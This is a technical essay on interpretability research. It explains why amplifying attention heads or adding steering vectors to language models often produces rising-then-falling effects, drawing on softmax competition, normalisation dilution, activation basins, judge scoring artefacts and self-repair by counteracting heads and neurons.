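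The pair of words comes from Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), who describe the same problem in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. A model can give the listed answer a low probability because much of the probability goes to unlisted correct wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this as the probability of all wordings of an answer minus that of the listed one. If "PC" is the unlisted wording, the result is 0.002 at $s=0$, 0.21 at $s=3$ and 0.88 at $s=6$. According to the same paper, other wordings can't change which listed answer wins if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. With "computer" and the neutral token on the list, this condition holds at $s=3$, where the gap is 0.36, but not at $s=6$, where it is 0.12.

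A logit difference avoids part of the problem, because a third token cannot affect the difference between two others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures for experiments that copy activations from one prompt's run into another's. They point out that a component which adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of measure can change which parts of a model seem important. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject's name accounted for more of the effect under probability than under logit difference.

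But a logit difference requires a comparison token, and the result can depend on which token is chosen. In the table, the target's lead over the neutral token rises by 6 while its lead over the rival falls by 6. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one is misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a logit difference can improve when an intervention merely damages the model. If the model strongly prefers a wrong answer, damage that pushes it towards random guessing weakens that preference, which looks like progress towards the right answer. They recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

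### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the single peak for a simplified language model and tests how far it holds in real ones. The paper studies steering, not the scaling of heads.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping groups of equal size and call each group a concept. The vocabulary in their example consists of three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters. Each context contains letters from only one group, though the next letter may come from another. A letter $z$ has probability $a_z$ after a context from its own group and a lower probability $b_z$ after any other context. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

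The model stores one freely adjustable vector for each context and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention heads, MLPs or normalisation. The theory assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. This is reasonable for data this simple, because a trial run reached a loss of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

A steering vector is the average of the vectors of several contexts from the target group minus the average over equally many contexts from outside it. Adding $s$ times this vector multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{sM(z)}$, after which softmax rescales the total to 1. $M(z)$, which corresponds to the slope $m_i$ above, is the average log-probability of $z$ in the target contexts minus its average in the others. For a token in the target group it equals $\log(a_z/b_z)$, which is positive,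 and for every other token it is zero or negative.

The steepest token is thus the one whose probability differs by the largest factor between the two kinds of context, and it may not be the most common token. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 has a slope of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A much rarer token with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005 has a slope of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, so it overtakes the first at high strength.

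Their first theorem is the single-peak rule for this model, which says that every token's probability peaks exactly once unless the token has the highest or lowest slope. As the strength increases, the average slope only rises, so it passes the slopes of tokens outside the target concept first, and these tokens all peak at lower strengths than the target tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there may be a useful middle range in which the target tokens are already likely but the model has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The peaks shift with the context, which is a reason to adapt the strength to each prompt.

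The second theorem concerns a whole concept. Let $F$ be the total probability of all tokens in a group, and let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the probability-weighted average slopes inside and outside it. Then

$$\frac{dF}{ds}=F\,(1-F)\,(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})$$

For the target concept, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ is always positive and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ never is, so $F$ keeps rising, roughly along an S-shaped curve. Single words within the concept can peak and fall while the concept as a whole never does. A concept that contains none of the steepest or shallowest tokens loses all its probability at large strengths in either direction. (The text of the paper describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered value, but the formula in the theorem gives a probability of zero.)

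The result for the target concept assumes that every token outside it has a slope of zero or less. This is stricter than necessary, because $F$ rises as long as the average slope inside the concept exceeds the average outside, so a comma with a small positive slope would not stop the rise. But if the comma had a steeper slope than any target word, it would eventually dominate the outside average, and the concept's probability would fall.

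The third theorem covers overall performance, measured by cross-entropy, which is the average of the negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Lower is better. For small $s$, the change is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}\approx\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the slopes in that context. The curve is U-shaped around zero, so steering in either direction makes predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance. For the simplified model that is right, because perfect training has already brought the loss to its minimum. A real model is not at a perfect minimum, so a small push in a favourable direction could lower its loss slightly.

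At very large strengths, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the steepest slope. In a real transformer, the final normalisation limits the size of the vector used to compute the logits, so the logits settle at values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. The probability may remain spread over several tokens, and cross-entropy levels off instead of growing without limit.

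### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. For most experiments they used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. They built each steering vector from 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and 500 that did not.

They plotted the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. Most had peaked at a lower strength and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. This selection leaves out tokens that peaked early and vanished, so peaks are probably even more common overall than in the plots. The pattern also appeared when the team steered only the last token's position, and when they built the vector from ten texts of each kind. The tokens that gained probability were mostly related to the concept in middle and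 late layers ("happiness" and "laughter" for joy), but often unrelated in early layers.

The evidence that the whole concept becomes steadily more likely is weaker. At each strength, the team sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts and used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each text expressed the concept. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but the researchers call the prediction only partially verified. The curves were less regular for early layers, Llama 2 and harder concepts such as lying.

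In some of the exceptions, a hyphen or full stop became the most probable next token over a range of strengths, and the model produced degenerate text with fewer words related to the concept. The same happens in the three-token example if the rival is a comma. In these cases the falling curve does reflect a loss of the behaviour, even though the steering vector may still be raising the logits of the intended words.

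Another exception shows that scoring errors alone can make a curve non-monotonic. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. After the researchers added examples of such near misses to the judge's instructions, most of the early spike disappeared.

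Measuring only concept probability can also miss a decline in quality. The judge's original instructions accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a model that repeated "murderous" would have scored well for evil. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the team steered harder towards evil. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flattened at large strengths, as predicted.

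### From steering to scaling a head

Multiplying a head's output by $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha-1)a$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is the vector the head normally writes. Suppose that no later component responds to this change and that the final normalisation keeps dividing by the same number $\sigma$. Each logit then moves in a straight line:

$$z_i(\alpha)=z_i(1)+(\alpha-1)\,\frac{a\cdot u_i}{\sigma}$$

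Here $u_i$ is the unembedding vector for token $i$, with any fixed normalisation weights folded in. The single-peak rule applies exactly, with $s=\alpha-1$ and slopes equal to the head's direct contributions to the logits. An experimenter could compute these slopes for the whole vocabulary from one run of the unmodified model and predict the multiplier at which each token's probability should peak. The slopes vary between prompts because $a$ does.

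Neither condition holds exactly in a normal transformer. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from holding normalisation fixed. They subtracted each GPT-2 small head's output from the final residual stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, once with normalisation recomputed and once with it fixed. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model they retrained to work without normalisation. A model retrained with normalisation still had an error of 58%, so retraining alone did not remove it.

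These figures are for removing a head, and a large multiplier changes the residual stream more. But a change in $\sigma$ rescales all the logits by roughly the same percentage, so the error should be smaller for a small difference between two logits than for the logits themselves.

The other condition, that nothing downstream responds, is hardest to meet for heads in early and middle layers. The heads that Floro and Benedetto scaled lie between 20% and 38% of the way through their models, so many later components can respond to them. The steering experiments suggest that these responses matter. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the final layer, the tokens with the most extreme slopes dominated at high strength, as the simple theory predicts. When they steered intermediate layers, individual tokens still rose and fell, but the ones that dominated were generally not those with the most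 extreme slopes.

A rival token could plausibly explain some results from scaled heads, such as the rise in invalid answers when Yu and colleagues applied their interventions to subjects other than capitals. The memory head mainly promotes place names. If turning it up raises the logits of those names faster than those of the memorised and in-context answers, both answers can lose probability even if their own logits rise. Confirming this would require the logits of the invalid answers. A rival token outside the three answer options cannot explain Llama's drop in binding strength, because such tokens cancel out of that measure.

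Some reversals also occur in experiments with only two possible answers. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say things typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general push towards "Yes" would not have counted as success. For narcissism and two similar traits, the log-odds of the matching answer rose roughly linearly with steering strength from −3 to 3, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve. For two personas based on moral nihilism, the log-odds rose this way only from −1.5 to 1.5.

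At larger strengths the probability no longer moved in a single direction. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes the model's activations outside the region where they represent the persona linearly. A third token could take probability from both "Yes" and "No" but could not change the odds between them. If those odds reverse direction, the logits must have stopped changing linearly with steering strength.

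## Overshooting inside the network: normalisation and unfamiliar activations

Two things inside the network can stop the logits from changing linearly with the strength of an intervention. Normalisation can shrink every other signal when one signal grows, and a strong enough intervention can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

### How one signal dilutes the rest

Most recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The result has the same length however long the original was. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, treat the residual stream as a sum of signals $x_j$ that carry different pieces of information. Leaving out a constant, a later layer then receives each signal as

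$$\frac{x_k}{\left|\sum_j x_j\right|}$$

The denominator is the length of the whole sum, so when one signal grows, the layer receives less of all the others.

In a toy example, a context signal has size 3 and a head's signal, at right angles to it, has size $\alpha$. The stream then has length $\sqrt{9+\alpha^2}$. Suppose a behaviour needs both signals and its strength is their product after normalisation, $3\alpha/(9+\alpha^2)$:

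| α | Context signal | Head's signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

At $\alpha=9$ the behaviour is no stronger than at $\alpha=1$, even though the head's signal grew throughout. A behaviour that depended only on the head's signal would follow the third column and level off near 1. Dilution can therefore flatten almost any curve, but it makes a curve fall only if the behaviour also depends on something else in the stream.

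Real models compute products of this kind. Most have gated MLPs, which multiply two readings of the normalised stream, and attention scores multiply a query by a key. Suppose a later head matches tokens by the context signal alone, and the experimenter has scaled the first head at every position. The later head's scores are then proportional to the square of the second column, which falls from 0.9 at $\alpha=1$ to 0.1 at $\alpha=9$. Its attention flattens, and it copies less from the token it would normally attend to most. Scaling one head's output can thus have the same effect on a later head as reducing the later head's attention scores directly.

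Menary and colleagues tested how well attention tolerates such interference in models trained to add numbers. When they changed the lengths of the queries, keys and values by up to about 10%, attention switched to a different token in about 1% of cases. Mild dilution should therefore rarely break a mechanism outright, but the ninefold drop in the toy example is far larger than any change they tested.

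The multiplier at which the product peaks depends on the head's share of the stream. If the head normally writes a vector of length $h$, at right angles to everything else in the stream, and everything else has length $R$, the peak is at $\alpha=R/h$. A head whose output is a twentieth as long as the rest would have to be scaled up 20 times to reach the peak. Behaviours that need more signals peak at a lower multiplier. With $k$ other signals in the product, the peak is at $R/(h\sqrt{k})$, so a behaviour that needs four other signals peaks at half the multiplier of one that needs only one.

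This makes dilution an unlikely cause of the drop in Llama's binding strength. For a single product to peak near $\alpha=2$, the scaled part would have to be about half as long as everything else in the stream, but Floro and Benedetto scaled only part of the output of two heads in that model. Dilution is more plausible when the curve peaks at a much larger multiplier or when many heads share one multiplier.

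Later layers also lose influence on the stream itself. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* uses the term "layernorm blindness" for the fact that layers receive no information about the stream's length. As *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) explains, they may add too little when the stream is long, and the existing contents then overshadow their contributions. (The same paper finds that this alone does not fully explain why layers correct one another.)

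Some architectures, such as Gemma 2, limit the problem by also normalising the output of each attention layer before adding it to the stream. Scaling up a head before that step leaves the layer's total contribution about the same size and mainly shrinks the contributions of the other heads in the layer. The same multiplier is therefore a milder intervention in Gemma 2 than in Llama, which could be one reason Gemma's binding curves were still rising at $\alpha=3$.

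### Evidence for dilution

Trained models appear to rely on dilution in normal operation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a few fixed entries of the residual stream with very large values on almost every token. The learned weights that normalisation applies to these entries are tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1, so little of their value reaches later layers. Their main effect is to lengthen the vector, which makes normalisation shrink all the other entries.

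To test whether this matters, the team trained models with 2 billion parameters. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but the final loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22. Part of that rise may come from the much lower learning rate this version needed. When the team instead kept normalisation and capped activations at 100, training broke down. In models that already contain very large activations, the residual stream vector is already long, so a single head would need an even larger multiplier to dilute it noticeably.

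Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, measured dilution by changing one large entry of the activations in Wan2.1-1.3B, a transformer that generates video. When they set the entry to zero at selected tokens, the outputs of the next block's attention and MLP layers at those tokens were 1.3 to 1.5 times their usual size. When they raised it to 2.5 times the largest value found at any video token, both layers' outputs were about half their usual size.

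Larger values meant smaller contributions throughout the sweep. Cheng and colleagues did not scale attention heads in this experiment, and a video model may differ from a language model, but the result shows that enlarging one component can halve what later layers contribute. Whether a behaviour then peaks depends on how it combines the signals, which they did not study.

### Leaving the natural range

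Normalisation standardises a vector's length, but its direction can still be unfamiliar to later layers. An activation's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. Training shapes how later layers respond to values within that range but does little to constrain how they respond to values outside it.

In the toy example, raising $\alpha$ rotates the stream away from the context signal and towards the head's. The angle is 18° at $\alpha=1$, 45° at 3 and 72° at 9, and never reaches 90°. Equal increases in $\alpha$ therefore have less and less effect on what later layers receive. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the general rule that normalisation removes any change along the vector's own direction and divides the rest by the vector's size. Once the head's output dominates the stream, a larger multiplier mostly adds length, which normalisation removes.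 Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar limit for the logits at very large steering strengths.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) examined how models respond as the stream's direction changes. The researchers gradually moved the stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output changed little within certain regions and sharply at the boundaries between them. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

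In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream near the start of six models, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activations near the end moved. Small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to directions that separate two concepts, such as male and female, than to mixtures of two such directions.

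The difference is modest. The researchers fitted an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean the model has no preferred directions. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, that exponent implies that an even mixture of them needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. A head that writes a blend of concepts might therefore need a slightly higher multiplier to have any effect. Both studies measured changes in activations or outputs, but a large change may not be the one an experimenter wants.

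### Basins and the right dose

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped these regions in more detail and used them to choose steering strengths. They took an activation $x$ and a direction $u$ at right angles to it, and moved along a circle:

$$\gamma(\theta)=|x|\,(u\sin\theta+\hat{x}\cos\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length as the original activation. The researchers passed the points through one or more layers and measured the speed of the output, meaning how far it moved per small change in angle. Where the speed is low, the layers bring nearby activations closer together relative to their surroundings. These regions are called basins, and the faster regions around them form barriers.

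They chose circles because straight lines were hard to interpret. Far along a line, some models' layers added a nearly constant vector, whatever the exact input.

Activations from real text sat in basins separated by barriers, while artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. As artificial activations passed through more layers, their lengths grew at rates closer to those of natural ones, which the researchers interpret as error correction. A model may therefore undo a small intervention before it reaches the output.

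A push into another basin can have a lasting effect. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and its later tokens also fell into the refusal basin without further steering.

Basins could produce a curve with three stages. Suppose that in the toy example the second basin lies between 30° and 60° from the context signal (these angles are invented). The stream would cross those boundaries at $\alpha=1.7$ and $\alpha=5.2$. Between 1 and 1.7 the model would behave almost normally, because later layers would correct the change. Between 1.7 and 5.2 it would show the second basin's behaviour. Beyond 5.2 the stream would enter a different basin, or a region that ordinary text never reaches, and the behaviour would fail. If the boundaries vary between prompts,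 averaging over many prompts would blur these steps into a smooth rise and fall.

Finlayson and colleagues tested part of this idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average layer-16 activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia and added the difference to activations from English text. They checked whether the most probable next token was in Chinese, in another language, or neutral, such as punctuation.

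The researchers compared several ways to set the strength. One was to use the difference vector as it was, and another was to tune a single multiplier on 1,000 activations. Their own method looked for basins separately for each activation and chose the strength that would land it at the slowest point of a basin in the steering direction. If there was a basin only in the opposite direction, which often happened when the output was already Chinese, the method did not steer at all. An "oracle" tried different strengths for each activation and kept the one that worked best. The table gives the percentages of Chinese and other-language tokens, with neutral tokens making up the rest:

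| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| One tuned strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Set by basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Oracle | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The basin method beat the tuned strength in both settings, by one point on Wikipedia and three on web text. With one tuned strength, 8.2% of tokens on web text were in the wrong language. Choosing the best strength for each token, as the oracle does, would have removed about half of those failures, which shows how much the best strength varies. The basin method removed about a fifth.

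Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering fails when it undershoots or overshoots the target basin. Their results support the broader claim that basins help predict a good steering strength, but do not show which failures came from too much steering and which from too little. The steering vectors they used were also large enough to change the output language, whereas a single head may write too little to move the residual stream into another basin at any reasonable multiplier.

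### Why the shape of the curve is not enough

A formula based on leaving the natural range can fit measured curves well without showing that this is what happened. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers handle them less reliably as steering moves them away from it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, model the log-odds that a model favours a concept at strength $m$ as

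$$(a m+\beta)\,D(m)+b,\qquad D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

The first factor is the straight line expected without any loss of reliability, and $D$ represents that loss. Most fits explained more than 95% of the variance in measurements from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The same formula describes dilution. With $a=1/3$, $L=9$, $p=1$ and the other constants set to zero, it becomes the toy product $3m/(9+m^2)$. Changing $p$ to 1/2 gives the saturating curve for a behaviour that needs only the head's signal. The fits therefore cannot distinguish an unfamiliar activation from a diluted one. Distinguishing them would require measuring the distance from natural activations separately, instead of inferring the loss of reliability from the curve it is supposed to explain.

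### Has the trait weakened, or has the text fallen apart?

When researchers measure a behaviour by judging generated text, their measurements may also decline because the text becomes too incoherent for anyone to recognise the behaviour in it.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, and imitations of pirates and Marie Curie. They added steering vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. On average, trait scores rose with the coefficient at first, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. For a minority of behaviours, mostly involving formatting or style, trait scores kept rising with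 stronger steering.

That exception fits the idea that incoherence lowers the other trait scores, because a judge can still see double spacing in incoherent text but would struggle to tell whether the text is conscientious. The evidence is mixed, however, because steering often produced capital letters less reliably than a simple instruction did.

How researchers treat unreadable answers can determine whether the curve rises or falls. Suppose that at moderate strength every answer is readable and scores 80 for the trait. At high strength, half the answers are readable and score 90, and half are gibberish and score 10. The average falls to 50 even though the readable answers show the trait more strongly. If the researchers exclude the gibberish, the average rises to 90. Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing if the judge refused to score it or put less than a quarter of its probability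 on numbers. Their averages at high coefficients may therefore cover a selected set of answers, and the published curves do not show how many were missing.

Excluding unreadable answers introduces another bias, because the answers that remain may be those that steering affected least. The trait score could then fall even if steering strengthened the trait in the excluded answers. A lenient judge can instead make the score too high, as in the steering experiments where repeating "murderous" would have counted as a success.

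Part of the decline may also come from a poor estimate of the steering vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples still worked at higher ones. A small sample presumably leaves more unrelated content in the vector, and a large coefficient amplifies this content along with the trait. A head's output can also contain unrelated content, but collecting more examples will not remove it.

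Scoring fixed answers avoids the need to judge incoherent text. Xu and colleagues paired answers that differ in the target concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They measured preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds of producing either one instead of something else. Preference typically rose linearly and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions.

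This suggests that a model can keep its preference for a concept after largely losing the ability to write about it. Some of the inverted-U curves in judged text may therefore reflect lost coherence more than a weaker trait. But the comparison is indirect, since Bas and Novak used a different model and mostly different behaviours. At very low utility, measuring preference also means comparing two answers the model would almost never give.

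Even when scoring generated text, researchers can limit the problem by setting a minimum for coherence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion after a system prompt had told it to behave otherwise. They picked the settings with the highest trait scores among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Adding a fixed vector worked at suitable layers, but in the compassion test it severely damaged coherence when applied to later layers at high strengths.

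They also tried methods that move an activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary. One of these moves it to a target based on the values seen in honest or compassionate answers. In long conversations, these methods produced much less repetition than a fixed vector did. This fits the idea that leaving the natural range causes the damage. But they also leave many tokens unchanged, so a smaller total intervention could explain the improvement equally well.

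A similar problem arises when one score combines a behaviour with answer quality, as in an early experiment on attention heads. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifted the outputs of a limited number of heads along directions associated with truthful answers. This raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The combined score, truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, rose and then fell as the shift grew stronger. An answer such as "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative, so the combined score can peak even if the model becomes more truthful at every step. Similarly, Llama's summed accuracies peaked in the cultural-binding experiment although neither accuracy did.

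Floro and Benedetto computed Llama's binding strength from the probabilities of three fixed answer options, so its drop cannot come from a judge failing to read bad text. Amplification could still have damaged the computation behind those probabilities, but their curve alone cannot show whether it did.

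## Heads that push back against an amplified head

Some later components read what an earlier head has added to the residual stream and write output that counteracts it. Their response depends on what the head has written, whereas normalisation weakens other signals regardless of the content. If the counteracting output grew faster than the head's own signal, amplifying the head would weaken the behaviour it supports. Researchers have studied such components mainly by removing heads, and in most detail in GPT-2 small.

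### Copy suppression

The usual test case is indirect object identification. The model receives a prompt such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once. Experimenters measure the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul".

In GPT-2 small, three name-mover heads perform most of the final step. They attend from the last position to "Anna" and copy it, which raises its logit. Two other heads lower that logit, and for some time it was unclear why a model would contain heads that work against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the stronger of the two, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero).

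Earlier components raise the logit of a token that already occurs in the text. L10H7's query encodes this prediction, so the head attends to the token's earlier occurrence and writes a vector that lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict a second "love", and L10H7 suppresses it, which helps "war" become the top prediction. In the naming task the copied token is correct, so the same mechanism lowers the logit of the right answer, though not enough to change the model's top choice.

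The weights of L10H7 support this account. McDougall and colleagues built a query from the vector that predicts a given token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 96% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token itself. In 85% of cases, a token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When the team removed everything the head does on ordinary web text except copy suppression, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

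The name movers also control how L10H7 behaves in the naming task. When the researchers replaced the name movers' signal to L10H7 with one from prompts about other people, L10H7 attended almost equally to the two names. L10H7 also responds to information in the signal other than the prediction of the correct name. The part of the name movers' output perpendicular to that name's unembedding vector influenced L10H7's attention slightly more than the part parallel to it.

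This dependence could make L10H7 relevant to amplification, because L10H7 can subtract more as the name movers write more. A head that promoted another answer regardless of what the name movers wrote would subtract the same amount at every multiplier.

### What removing a head reveals

Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so it lowers the correct name's logit by less and the model recovers part of what it lost. This is one form of self-repair, which makes an ablated head look less important than it is. When McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers, L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

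Backup heads supplied much of the rest. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and copy it themselves once the name movers are ablated. Backup heads and negative heads both help after an ablation, but they should respond differently to amplification. Backup heads contribute little in the unmodified model, so they can't reduce their contribution much when the name movers get stronger. A negative head can keep increasing its opposition until it attends only to the name. A large amount of self-repair after an ablation therefore doesn't reliably predict strong resistance to amplification.

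Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. Most ablations affected only a few later layers. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most probable token. This may matter more for amplification, because if amplifying a head makes the token it promotes the most probable one, these layers would start to lower that token's logit.

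In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text instead of a single task. Later components typically restored part of a head's direct effect, but the share varied greatly across heads and tokens. Sometimes they overcorrected, so removing a head that directly supported the right token raised that token's logit. On such a token, the dose-response curve is lower at $\alpha=1$ than at $\alpha=0$, even though the head's direct effect is positive. Averaging over many tokens hides these cases.

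Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons that vary by prompt. These neurons normally erase part of an earlier head's output, and they erase less when that head is removed. The researchers call this anti-erasure.

They attribute another share, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Their formula for this effect can be written as

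$$z'=\frac{S}{S'}\,(z+\Delta)$$

where $z$ is the correct token's logit before the change, $\Delta$ is the change in the head's direct effect, and $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after. It also applies to amplification. Suppose the logit is 10 and tripling a head adds 1. If the stream becomes 5% longer, the logit rises only to 10.5. If it becomes 10% longer, the logit stays at 10, and the gain disappears without any opposing head or neuron. By contrast, a logit difference that started at 1.5 and gained 1 would still reach 2.3 after a 10% increase in length.

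### Measuring opposition by dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal in steps to test whether later components switch on after an ablation or respond in proportion throughout. Their October 2026 paper argues that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition already active in the unmodified model.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, as "The Louvre is in Paris" differs from "The Louvre is in Madrid". In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the team calls the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers set the activation of a core neuron to

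$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one. At $\lambda=1$ the model is unmodified. At $\lambda=0$ the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the activation that belongs to the partner. The team also tested −3, −5 and −7, which push the core further in the partner's direction than the partner itself does.

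The dose $\lambda$ is easy to confuse with the multiplier $\alpha$. Both equal 1 in the unmodified model, but $\alpha$ multiplies the whole activation, including whatever the two statements have in common, while $\lambda$ changes only the difference between them. Converting one to the other requires both activations:

| Activation on this prompt | Activation on its partner | λ at α = 0 | λ at α = 2 | λ at α = 3 |
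|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The two scales agree only in the first row, where the midpoint is zero. In the last row, doubling the activation erases the difference between the prompts, and tripling it produces exactly the partner's activation. Amplification therefore moves a component towards the opposite answer whenever the partner's activation has the same sign as the normal one and is further from zero.

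Ordinary ablations also correspond to different doses on different prompts. Setting an activation to zero gives $\lambda=-2$ in the second row and $\lambda=2$ in the third. Replacing it with a value from a random prompt of the same task gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on the kind of prompt drawn. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw could come from such uneven doses, even if every later component responded predictably.

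### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction here is a single MLP neuron or a part of an attention head or MLP that always writes along the same vector. The researchers replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, in a model dosed in the mirror-image way, and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong answers shrank. Within the natural range, from $\lambda=-1$ to $\lambda=1$, the contribution of direction $r$ roughly followed

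$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The paper calls this an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero. The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and the slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes less to the right answer as the core's signal strengthens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

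Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. About three quarters of the 68 were MLP neurons. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for models as a whole, because the team had selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

One counterweight in Qwen illustrates the law. Its constant is −1.79 and its slope is −1.16, so the line predicts contributions of −2.95 at $\lambda=1$, −1.79 at 0 and −0.63 at −1. The neuron opposes the right answer at all three doses, but less as the core weakens. Someone who measured only the model's recovery after an ablation could mistakenly conclude that the neuron had started to support the right answer.

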